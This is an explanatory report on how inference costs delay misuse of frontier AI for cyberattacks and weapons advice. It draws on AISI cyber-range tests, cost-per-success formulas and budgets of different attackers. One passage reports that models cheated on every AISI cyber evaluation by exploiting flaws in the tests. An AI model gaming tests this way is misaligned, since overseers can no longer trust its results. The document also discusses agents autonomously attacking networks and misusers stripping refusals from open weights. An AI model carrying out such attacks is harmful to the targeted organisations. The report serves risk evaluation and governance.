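# How long high running costs limit access to dangerous AI capabilities

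## What it costs to run a frontier model, and why cost might limit misuse

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Some of their abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or giving expert advice on dangerous pathogens, would be harmful if misused, but the models are expensive to run on hard tasks. As long as a harmful task costs more than a would-be misuser will pay, the cost prevents that misuse, even if every other protection fails. This protection wears off as computing gets cheaper. How soon it wears off, and for whom, affects when a developer can safely release a model and how long everyone else has to prepare.

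### Training, inference and the price of a token

Training an AI model and running it both cost money. In training, a developer feeds a neural network enormous amounts of text and then refines the result. This produces the model's weights (or parameters), the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model is called inference. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates total computation as roughly N × D for the first stage of training, plus whatever the later refinement takes, plus d × N × I for inference. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, d is the number of times people use the model, and I is the length of an answer. Ord's typical figures for a model of GPT-4's generation are a trillion parameters, ten trillion tokens of training text and a thousand tokens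 per answer. On those figures, inference has used more computation than training after about ten billion answers.

A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI estimates in *Model Pricing* that a token is about three to four English characters. Providers set prices per million tokens and charge more for output, which the model writes, than for input, which it reads. OpenAI bills separately for input, output and "cached" input, which is text the model has recently processed and can reuse at a discount. Its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, costs $10 per million tokens of input, $1 of cached input and $50 of output. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Anthropic's model of that name at $8 for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. An agent that works for hours keeps rereading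 its own notes, so cached input can make up most of its tokens. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis assumes seven parts cached input to two parts fresh input and one part output, which gives an average price of $7.70 per million tokens.

The number of tokens a task takes depends partly on how hard the user tells the model to try. Test-time compute is the computation a model spends on one task while it runs, and a user can raise it by letting the model reason for longer. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings. Artificial Analysis ran the same set of tests at each:

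| Effort setting | Output tokens, whole test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 |
| Medium | 18.2 million | 52 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 |
| Xhigh | 32.3 million | 55 |
| Max | 54.3 million | 57 |

The first eight million extra tokens raised the score by nine points, and the next 36 million raised it by five. A capability that appears only at the top of a model's range will therefore cost several times as much as the model's ordinary work.

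Price per token is also a poor guide to price per task because models differ in how many tokens they need. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it had the same list price as Claude Fable 5.1 and the same score on the main index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it did the work for about 40% of the cost. According to the software company CloudZero, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task. He was selling a model with a high token price, but his point applies to misusers as much as to customers.

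Who can run a model, and on what terms, depends on who has the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them private and sells access through its own or its partners' services, where it can refuse requests. Anthropic, for example, redirects many biology and cybersecurity questions from Fable 5.2 to less capable models. Anyone can download, modify and run the weights of an open-weight model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the largest such models, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to SemiAnalysis. Whoever downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, which leaves the cost of running it as the only barrier to misuse.

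Someone misusing a closed model pays the provider's price, while someone using downloaded or stolen weights has to cover the chips, electricity and skill needed to run them. Providers sell the same model's tokens at very different prices. TrustList's directory page *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists that model at half the standard rate for batch jobs, twice the rate in fast mode and three times the rate in the fastest mode, a sixfold spread. A misuser who can wait pays the lowest rate. Prices also reflect costs other than running the model. A closed developer has to earn back what it spent on research and training, as an opinion piece in Palladium points out, while a company hosting someone else's open-weight model can charge for inference alone. But Ord notes that low costs per extra customer give AI companies a reason to price low and win the market. A list price can therefore be well above or below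 the true cost of computation.

### Cost per success

A misuser wants a working result, and pays for the failures on the way to it. The quantity to estimate is the cost per success:

**cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token) ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds**

In a hypothetical case, a model uses 10 million tokens per attempt to break into a certain kind of server, tokens cost $10 per million on average, and one attempt in twenty works. Each attempt costs $100, so a success costs $2,000 on average. If the model works twice as long and one attempt in five then works, each attempt costs $200, but a success costs only $1,000 on average. Because more test-time compute can lower the cost of a harmful result, an evaluator who estimates that cost at only one effort setting may miss the setting a sensible attacker would choose.

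*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes this ratio as a general measure of a language model's value for a given problem. If a model never succeeds at a task, its cost per success is infinite, and lower token prices don't help. Its user has to wait for a better model or a better method.

Dividing by the chance of success assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. *COGNITION* (2025) applies this calculation to a minor but real form of abuse: using AI models to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. The researchers measured how often a model solved each type of puzzle on a single try, then multiplied the cost of a call, taken from providers' price tables, by the expected number of tries. They switched off memory and tools so that one try could not influence the next, and they warn that the result covers only retries at a fixed success rate.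 In a separate experiment, they let the attacker remember past tries and whether each had passed, to see whether it could learn.

An attacker who learns from failure will pay less than the formula gives, while one who keeps running into the same obstacle may pay far more. In the server example, "one in twenty" could mean that the model always breaks into one server in twenty and never breaks into the others. A criminal who will take any victim can try different servers until an attack succeeds, so $2,000 is still about right. But if an attacker wants a particular server, it is probably one of the nineteen in twenty that the model can't break into, however many times it retries.

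An unlucky attacker will also need more attempts than the average. Even if the attempts are independent, twenty of them give only a 64% chance of at least one success. To be 95% sure of one, the attacker would need to budget for 59 attempts, or $5,900. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded. It is easy to see whether a CAPTCHA was solved, but checking advice on growing a pathogen might take weeks in a laboratory, and tokens could then be the smallest part of the cost.

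### The argument in four premises

The case that cost limits misuse rests on four premises, and an estimate of the delay tests them at different steps.

1. *Some dangerous capabilities appear first at high test-time compute.* The model manages the harmful task when it can work at great length, and fails at ordinary length. Evaluators test this by running the model on the task at several budgets, up to very large ones.
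2. *That much compute is expensive.* The same measurements, multiplied by current prices and divided by the success rate, give a figure in dollars.
3. *Some would-be misusers cannot pay.* Testing this means setting the figure against what different actors have, and what they would spend.
4. *The price then falls.* The historical rates at which prices have fallen give a first projection. The estimate then has to allow for better chips, for quantization (storing weights in fewer bits, so that the model runs more cheaply), for distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs) and for open-weight models that catch up.

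High running costs keep misusers out only if a dangerous capability needs more test-time compute than they can afford. If training alone produces the capability, it is available at ordinary prices and there is no cost barrier to measure. Where there is a barrier, the rate at which prices fall determines the delay between the capability's first appearance and the point when a given actor can afford it. Whether that delay is useful depends on what defenders do with it.

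*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models actors as weighing a capability's value to them against the cost of acquiring it. An actor with a large budget stays out if the return is too low, while one with little money but a strong motive may find the funds. As costs fall, the number of actors who want the capability grows steadily, even if policy doesn't change. Sytsma concludes that measures that raise the cost, such as export controls or rules on access to cloud computing, make a difference to actors for whom the decision is close, and only for a limited time.

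### Ord on stolen and open weights

When Ord wrote in October 2025, the gains from larger training runs seemed to be shrinking, and developers had turned to longer reasoning instead. Ord cites estimates that ten times more inference on a task improved performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training). The gains often levelled off after a few tenfold increases.

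If training stalls at about the level of GPT-5 and developers get their next gains by spending 100 times more inference on each task, the same stock of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. The first systems to match people at a job could then cost more than the people do. That would give policymakers time to see demonstrations, and safety researchers time to study the systems, before the systems changed much in the world. Stealing the weights would also gain a thief less, because the thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay to run the model, which in this scenario is most of the expense of using it at scale. Open-weight models would likewise be free to download but expensive to use. Ord concludes that securing weights would matter "somewhat" less, and that open releases would bring somewhat smaller benefits and risks.

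But Ord also notes that a thief may not want to run the model at scale. Someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon needs very good answers to a few questions, and can spend heavily on each. Longer inference also makes weaker models more capable, so more models can reach the dangerous level. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. For a few important tasks, the inference multiplier might be 100,000.

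At GPT-6 Astra's current price of $50 per million output tokens, Ord's typical thousand-token answer costs five cents. An answer that took 100,000 times as much spending would cost $5,000, which a determined individual could raise, but a million such answers would cost $5 billion. Someone with stolen or open weights would pay for computation instead of the list price, but the ratios between these costs would be the same.

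The conclusion about weights and the counterpoint are compatible, and which matters more depends on how many successes a harm requires. Fraud against the public needs thousands, so high running costs make it unprofitable. Building a single weapon might need only a handful of correct answers. Test-time compute can make such misuse easier, because a weaker model that once could not succeed at any price can now succeed at a high but finite cost. The counterpoint seems more worrying, since some of the worst misuse has the fewest steps to pay for.

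Ord observes that present methods of longer inference often reach a plateau that no amount of extra compute will pass, and that raising the plateau takes serious research. Developers have been doing that research, and OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Longer inference helps most where a solution is easy to verify, as in mathematics and programming, or where a task has many steps. It should therefore help more with finding software flaws than with laboratory work, where checking an idea takes more than computation.

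Ord doubts that the need for chips would give governments a way to intervene. Training a frontier model benefits from one enormous data centre, while inference can run in many ordinary ones, so export controls on chips and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers would probably work less well for inference.

This argument assumes that the extra inference happens when someone uses the model. In Ord's other scenario, it happens during training. A developer lets a model think at length, trains a new model to give the same answers without the thinking, and repeats. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned this way. It reached a rating of 5,185, far above any human, when it searched through possible moves. Without the search, it used a small fraction of the computation per move and still rated 3,055, the level of a professional player. If language models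 developed similarly, a dangerous capability could be cheap to run from the start, and the cost barrier would never form.

Ord noted that no laboratory had yet been seen to make the full cycle work for language models. Later events suggest at least a mixture of the two scenarios. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which suggests that the gains came from a better model and not just from longer thinking. Anton Leicht has also written about inference scaling and misuse, and his argument is mainly relevant to when to release a model.

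### A temporary monopoly

In a November 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong about how powerful AI becomes cheap, Felix Choussat bases the idea of a delay on the cost of building models and compares AI with cryptography. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 apiece, about $1 million today, for its codebreaking machines, and for decades afterwards governments could control the field because hardly anyone else could afford the equipment. The RSA encryption method became public in the late 1970s, but ordinary people did not have computers fast enough to run it until the early 1990s. Running costs therefore held back a method that anyone could read about for more than ten years. That delay did harm because encryption mostly protects people, but Choussat is concerned with a technology that favours attackers, where the same delay would be welcome.

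Choussat argues that the actors with the most computing power tend to reach each new capability first and have it to themselves for a while, because they also benefit from more efficient algorithms. If a better algorithm cuts the chips needed to train a model with some dangerous capability from 1,000 to 100, many smaller actors can afford to train one, but the owner of 1,000 chips can use the other 900 to build something stronger. Choussat calls this temporary monopoly a window for nonproliferation, because it gives time to find out whether the capability favours attackers and to decide how severe the restrictions need to be. Secrecy about algorithms and export controls on chips can lengthen the window, but not indefinitely, since other researchers will find the same ideas and other countries will build their own chips. Choussat regards the time as worthless unless governments use it to put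 a lasting solution in place.

The essay tries to estimate when high costs would limit access to one capability, expert scientific advice that could help someone make a biological weapon. It estimates that training such a model would take up to 10^35 operations, that a leading developer could afford this by the early 2030s, and that the cost would fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of that decade. Choussat treats the compute figure as an upper bound, and it already looks much too high for this capability. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, on sale since November 2026, has safeguards because it is capable enough in biology and chemistry that people could misuse it to build dangerous weapons.

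The monopoly also ends sooner than the falling cost of training would imply. A developer gives up exclusive use of a closed model on the day it starts selling access, and from then on only price and safeguards determine how much access each customer gets. Theft can end the monopoly even sooner. Choussat imagines a startup in 2035 that trains an AI biologist for $110 million and loses the weights to hackers, after which the model passes from buyer to buyer until someone publishes it and anyone with a few high-end consumer graphics cards can run it. That model spreads easily once published because it is cheap to run, but a stolen model in Ord's first scenario would be expensive to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each, far more than a few consumer cards hold. For models of that size, the cost of running the weights is still a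 barrier for people who can get them without paying for training.

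## Measuring what a dangerous capability costs to use

Running costs limit access to some dangerous capabilities more than others, depending on the task. To measure the barrier, an evaluator has to run a model on the harmful task, or on a safe imitation of it, and record the cost of each success. The best cost data is on cyberattacks, because evaluators can build a test network, let a model attack it, and see immediately whether it got in. They can't run an equivalent test with a pathogen. Most of the published figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after their release.

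### Capability as a curve

Most evaluations report a single score, such as the share of tasks a model solved. That score depends on how many tokens the evaluator let the model use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied this limit on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, other academic subjects and healthcare. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which are short, self-contained exercises, the success rate rose steadily with the token limit. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The latest models scored even higher with over 100 million.

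Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on public software benchmarks, and raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on a set of mathematical and academic questions. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI, like Ord, explains the difference by saying that compute helps most where work is easy to check. If a dangerous capability levelled off as performance on HealthBench did, running costs would not limit access to it.

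In a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety, and that developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic heavy use. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that comparing an agent's spending with a human's requires a common unit, such as dollars. It usually draws the agent's curve as more concave than the human's, meaning that returns on extra spending diminish sooner for the agent. METR thinks this is accurate for most tasks today but could change.

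Evaluators who test a model on a low budget can greatly underestimate what it can do, as AISI's time horizon results show. A model's time horizon is the length of task, timed on skilled humans, that it can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%. On the narrow cyber tasks, the best models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. At the average price of $7.70 per million tokens that Artificial Analysis calculated for GPT-6 Astra, those budgets would cost about $19 and $385 per task.

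A low token limit also makes progress look slower. Using the 2.5-million-token budget, AISI had earlier estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so low-budget tests increasingly understate what models can do. Despite the average gains, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set, so it is unsafe to infer the price of a particular harmful task from a model's overall score.

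### How tokens grow with the length of the task

Before running anything, an evaluator needs some idea of how large a budget to allow. AISI looked at 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and took the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each one. The number grew with the time a skilled human would need, as a power law:

**tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0**

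A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if the exponent k is 1, and five times as many if k is 0.7. AISI gives a rough scale of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week's work. Those numbers rise faster than the exponent allows, since a 40-hour week would need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude. In one long-running test by the research group Epoch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens rebuilding software, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. At $7.70 per million tokens, that would cost up to $7,700.

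The power law probably gives too low a price for a real misuser, because it describes the cheapest success by any of the models AISI had data on, and a misuser can't count on matching that. The time horizons, which require 80% reliability, suggest that the price rises more steeply with task length, since 20 times the budget extended the horizon only sevenfold. AISI also found a lot of variation around the trend and has tested it only in cybersecurity and software. The power law is still good enough for deciding when a test's token budget is too small. If an expert would need 100 hours for an attack, a model's failure after 2 million tokens is almost no evidence about whether it could succeed.

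### The Last Ones

Short exercises can't show whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, so AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Its designers planted a 32-step attack route for the model to find. In March 2026, AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the attack, and it later raised the estimate to roughly 20.

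The March estimate comes from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The improvement was log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The operator needed no particular skill to get this improvement.

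The best run reached 22 steps, more than two-thirds of the total, but AISI estimated that those steps made up only about 6 of the expert's 14 hours. According to The Decoder, a test of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and less with open-weight models. For $85, an attacker in early 2026 could buy a good part of an attack but not a complete one. The cost of a complete attack was unknown, and it was possible that no amount of spending would have produced one.

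Extending the line gives a crude estimate of the cost of finishing. If Opus 4.6 got the full 59% improvement, a tenfold increase in budget raised its average from 9.8 steps to about 15.6. At that rate, the remaining 16 steps would need nearly three more tenfold increases, or some 70 billion tokens, costing almost $60,000. The line could easily have flattened before then, and the average number of steps is a poor substitute for the chance of finishing. Still, $60,000 would have been a barrier for many people.

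That calculation became irrelevant within weeks, when a better model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. None of the models AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have missed the capability in all of them.

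Ten attempts can show that a capability exists, but they give only a rough estimate of what it costs to use. If 3 of the 10 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the cost per success could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 15 times the cost of one attempt.

### From a set of runs to a price

To calculate a price from runs like these, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as success. For an attack on a network, that might be control of the whole network, with no credit for completing 22 of 32 steps. The evaluator then runs the model several times with a generous token limit and records how many tokens each successful run had used when it succeeded. The same runs also cover every smaller budget, because the records show which runs had succeeded by that point.

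In a hypothetical case, a model makes ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens, at an average price of $1 per million. Six attempts succeed, after 28, 45, 50, 60, 70 and 80 million tokens, and the other four run to the limit. An attacker could have chosen to give up sooner:

| Give up after | Successes in ten attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 0 | $100 | No estimate |
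| 30 million | 1 | $298 | $298 |
| 50 million | 3 | $473 | $158 |
| 80 million | 6 | $653 | $109 |
| 100 million | 6 | $733 | $122 |

The lowest price is $109, for an attacker who gives up after 80 million tokens. Stopping earlier wastes money by abandoning attempts that were about to succeed, and stopping later wastes it on attempts that would never have succeeded. The evaluator should report the whole curve along with the lowest price. The method's one weakness is that a model told its limit may adjust its work to fit, so a run limited to 30 million tokens may go differently from the first 30 million tokens of a longer run. Some fresh attempts at the 80-million-token limit would help confirm that it is the cheapest.

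Extra tokens can go into one long attempt or several short ones. The table covers both, because an attacker who stops at 80 million tokens and starts again is making repeated attempts of a fixed length. A long attempt lets the model explore and correct its mistakes, while a fresh start helps when it is stuck on an approach that won't work. Which is cheaper depends on how the model tends to fail, and evaluators can only learn that from the runs.

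When every attempt fails, the results still set a lower limit on the price of a success. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. If each attempt cost $85, a success might cost as little as $330. An evaluator can't conclude from these results that the capability costs thousands of dollars to use, let alone that it doesn't exist, and would need more attempts to rule out a low price.

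### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that it had built over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was meant to test whether a model could find and exploit a way through a network whose designers had tried to anticipate attacks and had not deliberately included a route for attackers.

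AISI tested three OpenAI models, and expected the range to stay difficult for a good while. Two of the three solved it the first time it was in use, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives AISI's figures for time and cost:

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost per solve |
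|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs all come to around $10 per hour the model worked.

Every completed run succeeded, so the cost per attempt is almost the same as the cost per success. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would raise GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per success from $168 to about $215. The $168 figure is also a median, so it doesn't show the effect of a few very long runs, which an average would include. Correcting for either problem wouldn't change the order of magnitude. $168 is a better figure than the $50 run that got much of the attention, because a misuser can't choose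 in advance to get the cheapest of twelve runs.

The $429 cost also implies that the token budgets were large. At list price, it would have paid for more than 8 million tokens even if GPT-6 Astra had used only output tokens, its most expensive kind, and for 56 million with the mix Artificial Analysis assumes. AISI's old limit of 2.5 million tokens would have cut off a typical run long before it succeeded.

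The first model to solve Zero Energy did so for a few hundred dollars, which seems to conflict with the idea that dangerous capabilities are expensive when they first appear. But there may have been an earlier, more expensive stage that nobody measured. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If so, the capability existed months earlier at a higher price. Otherwise, it went from unavailable to cheap in one step, and cost never limited access to it. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy with a budget of several thousand dollars would help settle this.

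### What the test conditions do to the price

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so $168 is closer to the price of a successful attack for someone who has got round the safeguards, or has stolen the weights and removed the refusals, than for an ordinary customer. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refused requests use few tokens, so they add little to the bill directly. But they take up a misuser's time and may lead to the loss of the account, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. An evaluator should therefore give the price with safeguards off and treat the safeguards as a separate barrier.

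A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The $168 therefore excludes the cost of gaining that foothold, which could be anywhere from a small part to most of the total cost of a real attack. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which would allow the cost of each part to be measured.

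Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding. In a real company, defenders might notice the attack and shut it down, but they would have to be very effective to make the attack expensive. If they stopped nine attempts out of ten, the cost per success would rise from $168 to $1,680. Stopping 59 out of 60 would raise it to about $10,000. This calculation assumes that an attacker can keep trying, but a well-run company would be more alert after a failed attempt. For an attacker who needs to get into one particular company, detection may matter far more than the price of tokens.

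Other features of the range could raise or lower the price. It is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. They also had no internet access. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it measured what the models did in one environment and didn't look for their limits. All 23 successes were on the same network, so they show that the models can reliably solve that network, but not what share of other networks the models could solve.

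Results on real systems are less uniform. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates for the model of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17%. If 39% is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, rather than the share of challenges the model can solve, a success on a hard challenge takes between two and three attempts on average. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, Elite, at the budgets Irregular used, so the cost of solving one is still unknown.

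### Errors in pricing

The most common error is probably to stop the model too soon. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. Readers can easily spot this error if the evaluator reports why each run ended. If many failed runs ended at the token limit, or the success rate was still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound on capability and may greatly overstate the price. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which more compute no longer extends what a model can do. Until an evaluator reaches that point, it is safer to write "not solved for less than $500" than "not capable".

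Leaving out failed attempts, by contrast, makes a capability look cheaper than it is. In the hypothetical table, the six successful runs cost $56 each on average, about half the lowest true cost per success. A report that gives a cost per solve without the number of attempts, or gives only the best run, may contain this error. Counting runs in which the model cheated also understates the cost, because a model that passes by exploiting a flaw in the test has not shown that it could attack a real target. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating doesn't show up in the score, so someone has to read the records of the successful runs to find it.

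Multiplying the total number of tokens by a single list price gives an unreliable estimate, because prices vary by type of token. At GPT-6 Astra's standard rates, 100 million tokens cost $100 if they are all cached input, $770 with the mix Artificial Analysis assumes and $5,000 if they are all output. Long agent runs are usually nearer the low end because so much of their input is cached. AISI's figure for Opus, for example, is $85 for 100 million tokens. An estimate that doesn't break down tokens by type may therefore be far off. The best evidence is the actual bill for the runs, which the evaluator can then adjust for batch rates or for a misuser who has the weights.

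The price also depends on the agent software, the program that carries out a model's commands, stores its notes and decides what it reads next. With poor software, a capable model can lose track of what it has tried or spend millions of tokens on a tool that doesn't work. Signs of poor software are failures that have little to do with the task and a price that drops sharply when the evaluator changes only the software. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup for them. Attackers have months to improve their software after a release, while evaluators often have days before one. An estimate that will guide a release decision should use the best software available and allow for some later improvement.

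Most tests also start every run from scratch, but a real attacker may not have to. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model used progress a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. If a victim has only partly repaired the damage from an earlier attack, the next attack could cost much less than a test on a clean network suggests.

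Nearly all of these figures leave out human labour. The $168 for Zero Energy covers the model's work, but not the time people spend setting up the software, giving the model its goal or using the result. If that took a misuser ten hours, valued at $100 an hour, the labour would cost about six times as much as the tokens. Any estimate that counts only tokens and doesn't mention what the people running the test did has this problem. RAND found that agents can now write and run scripts that a novice once had to produce. It also found that installing an agent may still put off people without technical skills, although chatbots can help with that too. Skill can also reduce the token bill, since an expert can recognise a failing run and stop it after $20 instead of $200. The same attack may therefore cost a novice several times what it costs a professional.

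## Judging which actors the cost keeps out

Whether a cost of a few hundred dollars keeps anyone out depends on who is paying. To judge this, an evaluator compares the cost per success with two amounts: the money an actor can raise for the operation, and what a success would be worth to them. Other expenses, such as equipment, labour and laundering stolen money, reduce what is left for the model. The cost binds, meaning that it keeps the actor out, when:

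**cost per success > smaller of (money available, value of a success) − other costs**

Suppose a criminal has $20,000, expects to make $5,000 from a break-in and would spend $1,000 laundering it. That criminal would pay up to $4,000 for the model's work, even with more money in the bank. Someone willing to give everything they own for one success would be limited only by their wealth.

An actor who needs just one success also has to budget for bad luck, which can triple the cost. Someone with $300 and a single target can therefore only just afford an attack that costs $100 on average. A gang that attacks every week can budget for the average cost, because its luck evens out over many attacks.

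### What different actors can spend

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sorts attackers into five levels of capacity, each with a budget for a single operation. At the lowest level, RAND assumes one person with some security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. A capable professional hacker has several weeks and $10,000. Major criminal groups and well-resourced terrorist organisations have the equivalent of ten experienced people, several months and $1 million. A leading state can spend up to $10 million on a standard operation, and the top cyber powers can run more than 100 of these a year. They can spend up to $1 billion on each of their few highest-priority operations.

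RAND defined these levels to help companies plan their security. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws instead on what attackers have actually spent. A study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than $50,000. The man who stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 spent at most $75. By contrast, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million making the nerve agent sarin.

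Past spending is only a lower bound on what attackers could have paid. A plot that cost $5,000 may have had $50,000 behind it, and its planners may have seen nothing else worth buying. But these are the best figures available, and together with RAND's they give rough answers for four kinds of actor:

| Actor | $100 per success | $10,000 per success | $1 million per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with a few hundred dollars | Affordable | Out of reach | Out of reach |
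| Criminal group | Stops only very small thefts | Stops small thefts, not large extortion | Stops nearly all attacks |
| Ideological group seeking one severe success | Affordable | Affordable for many | Out of reach for almost all |
| State | Affordable | Affordable | Affordable if the target matters |

The individual is limited by cash. Chan points out in *AI risks from non-state actors* that several hundred dollars already buys access to models that perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Solving Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which is within the same budget. A cost of $10,000 would stop an individual with that budget, but not the lone professional in RAND's second level.

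A criminal group that can afford to spend $10,000 still won't do so to steal $3,000. Extortion can bring in much more. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes a research prototype of ransomware run by a language model, puts the average ransom payment at more than $2 million, which makes $10,000 a minor expense. Even spending $1 million per break-in could be profitable, but only if at least half the victims paid, and few groups could fund the attempts.

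An ideological group doesn't need a profit, so it is again limited by cash. A group with the budget of the more expensive European plots could pay $10,000, but it would have less left for everything else. At $1 million, the model alone would cost more than the entire September 11 attacks. Groups can occasionally raise far more, as Aum Shinrikyo did, so an evaluator worried about a single catastrophe can't treat $1 million as a complete barrier. Ord pointed out that such a group may need only a few successes.

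Cost hardly limits a state, which can compare the model's price with the cost of its own staff. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expected language models to add little to sophisticated state attacks because states already had all the resources they needed, but they were writing about much weaker models than those that later solved Zero Energy. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Evaluators therefore need to ask what the model lets states do that they couldn't do before.

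Any of these actors may also have a cheaper way to get the same result. A gang that can hire a hacker for $5,000 won't pay $10,000 for a model to do the job. The price keeps the gang from using AI, but the attack still happens, so the evaluator shouldn't count the attack as prevented.

### Crime that has to make a profit

The best evidence on whether AI-run crime is profitable comes from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so researchers can put a dollar value on the flaw. In a December 2025 study published by Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran AI agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, using a simulator so that no real money moved.

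Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. GPT-5 found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and brought in $1,847, a profit of $109.

That is a margin of about 6%, so the operation would have lost money if tokens had cost 7% more. If they had cost half as much, total profit would have risen from $218 to $1,956. Small changes in price matter a great deal to criminals with margins this thin, but hardly affect those with large margins.

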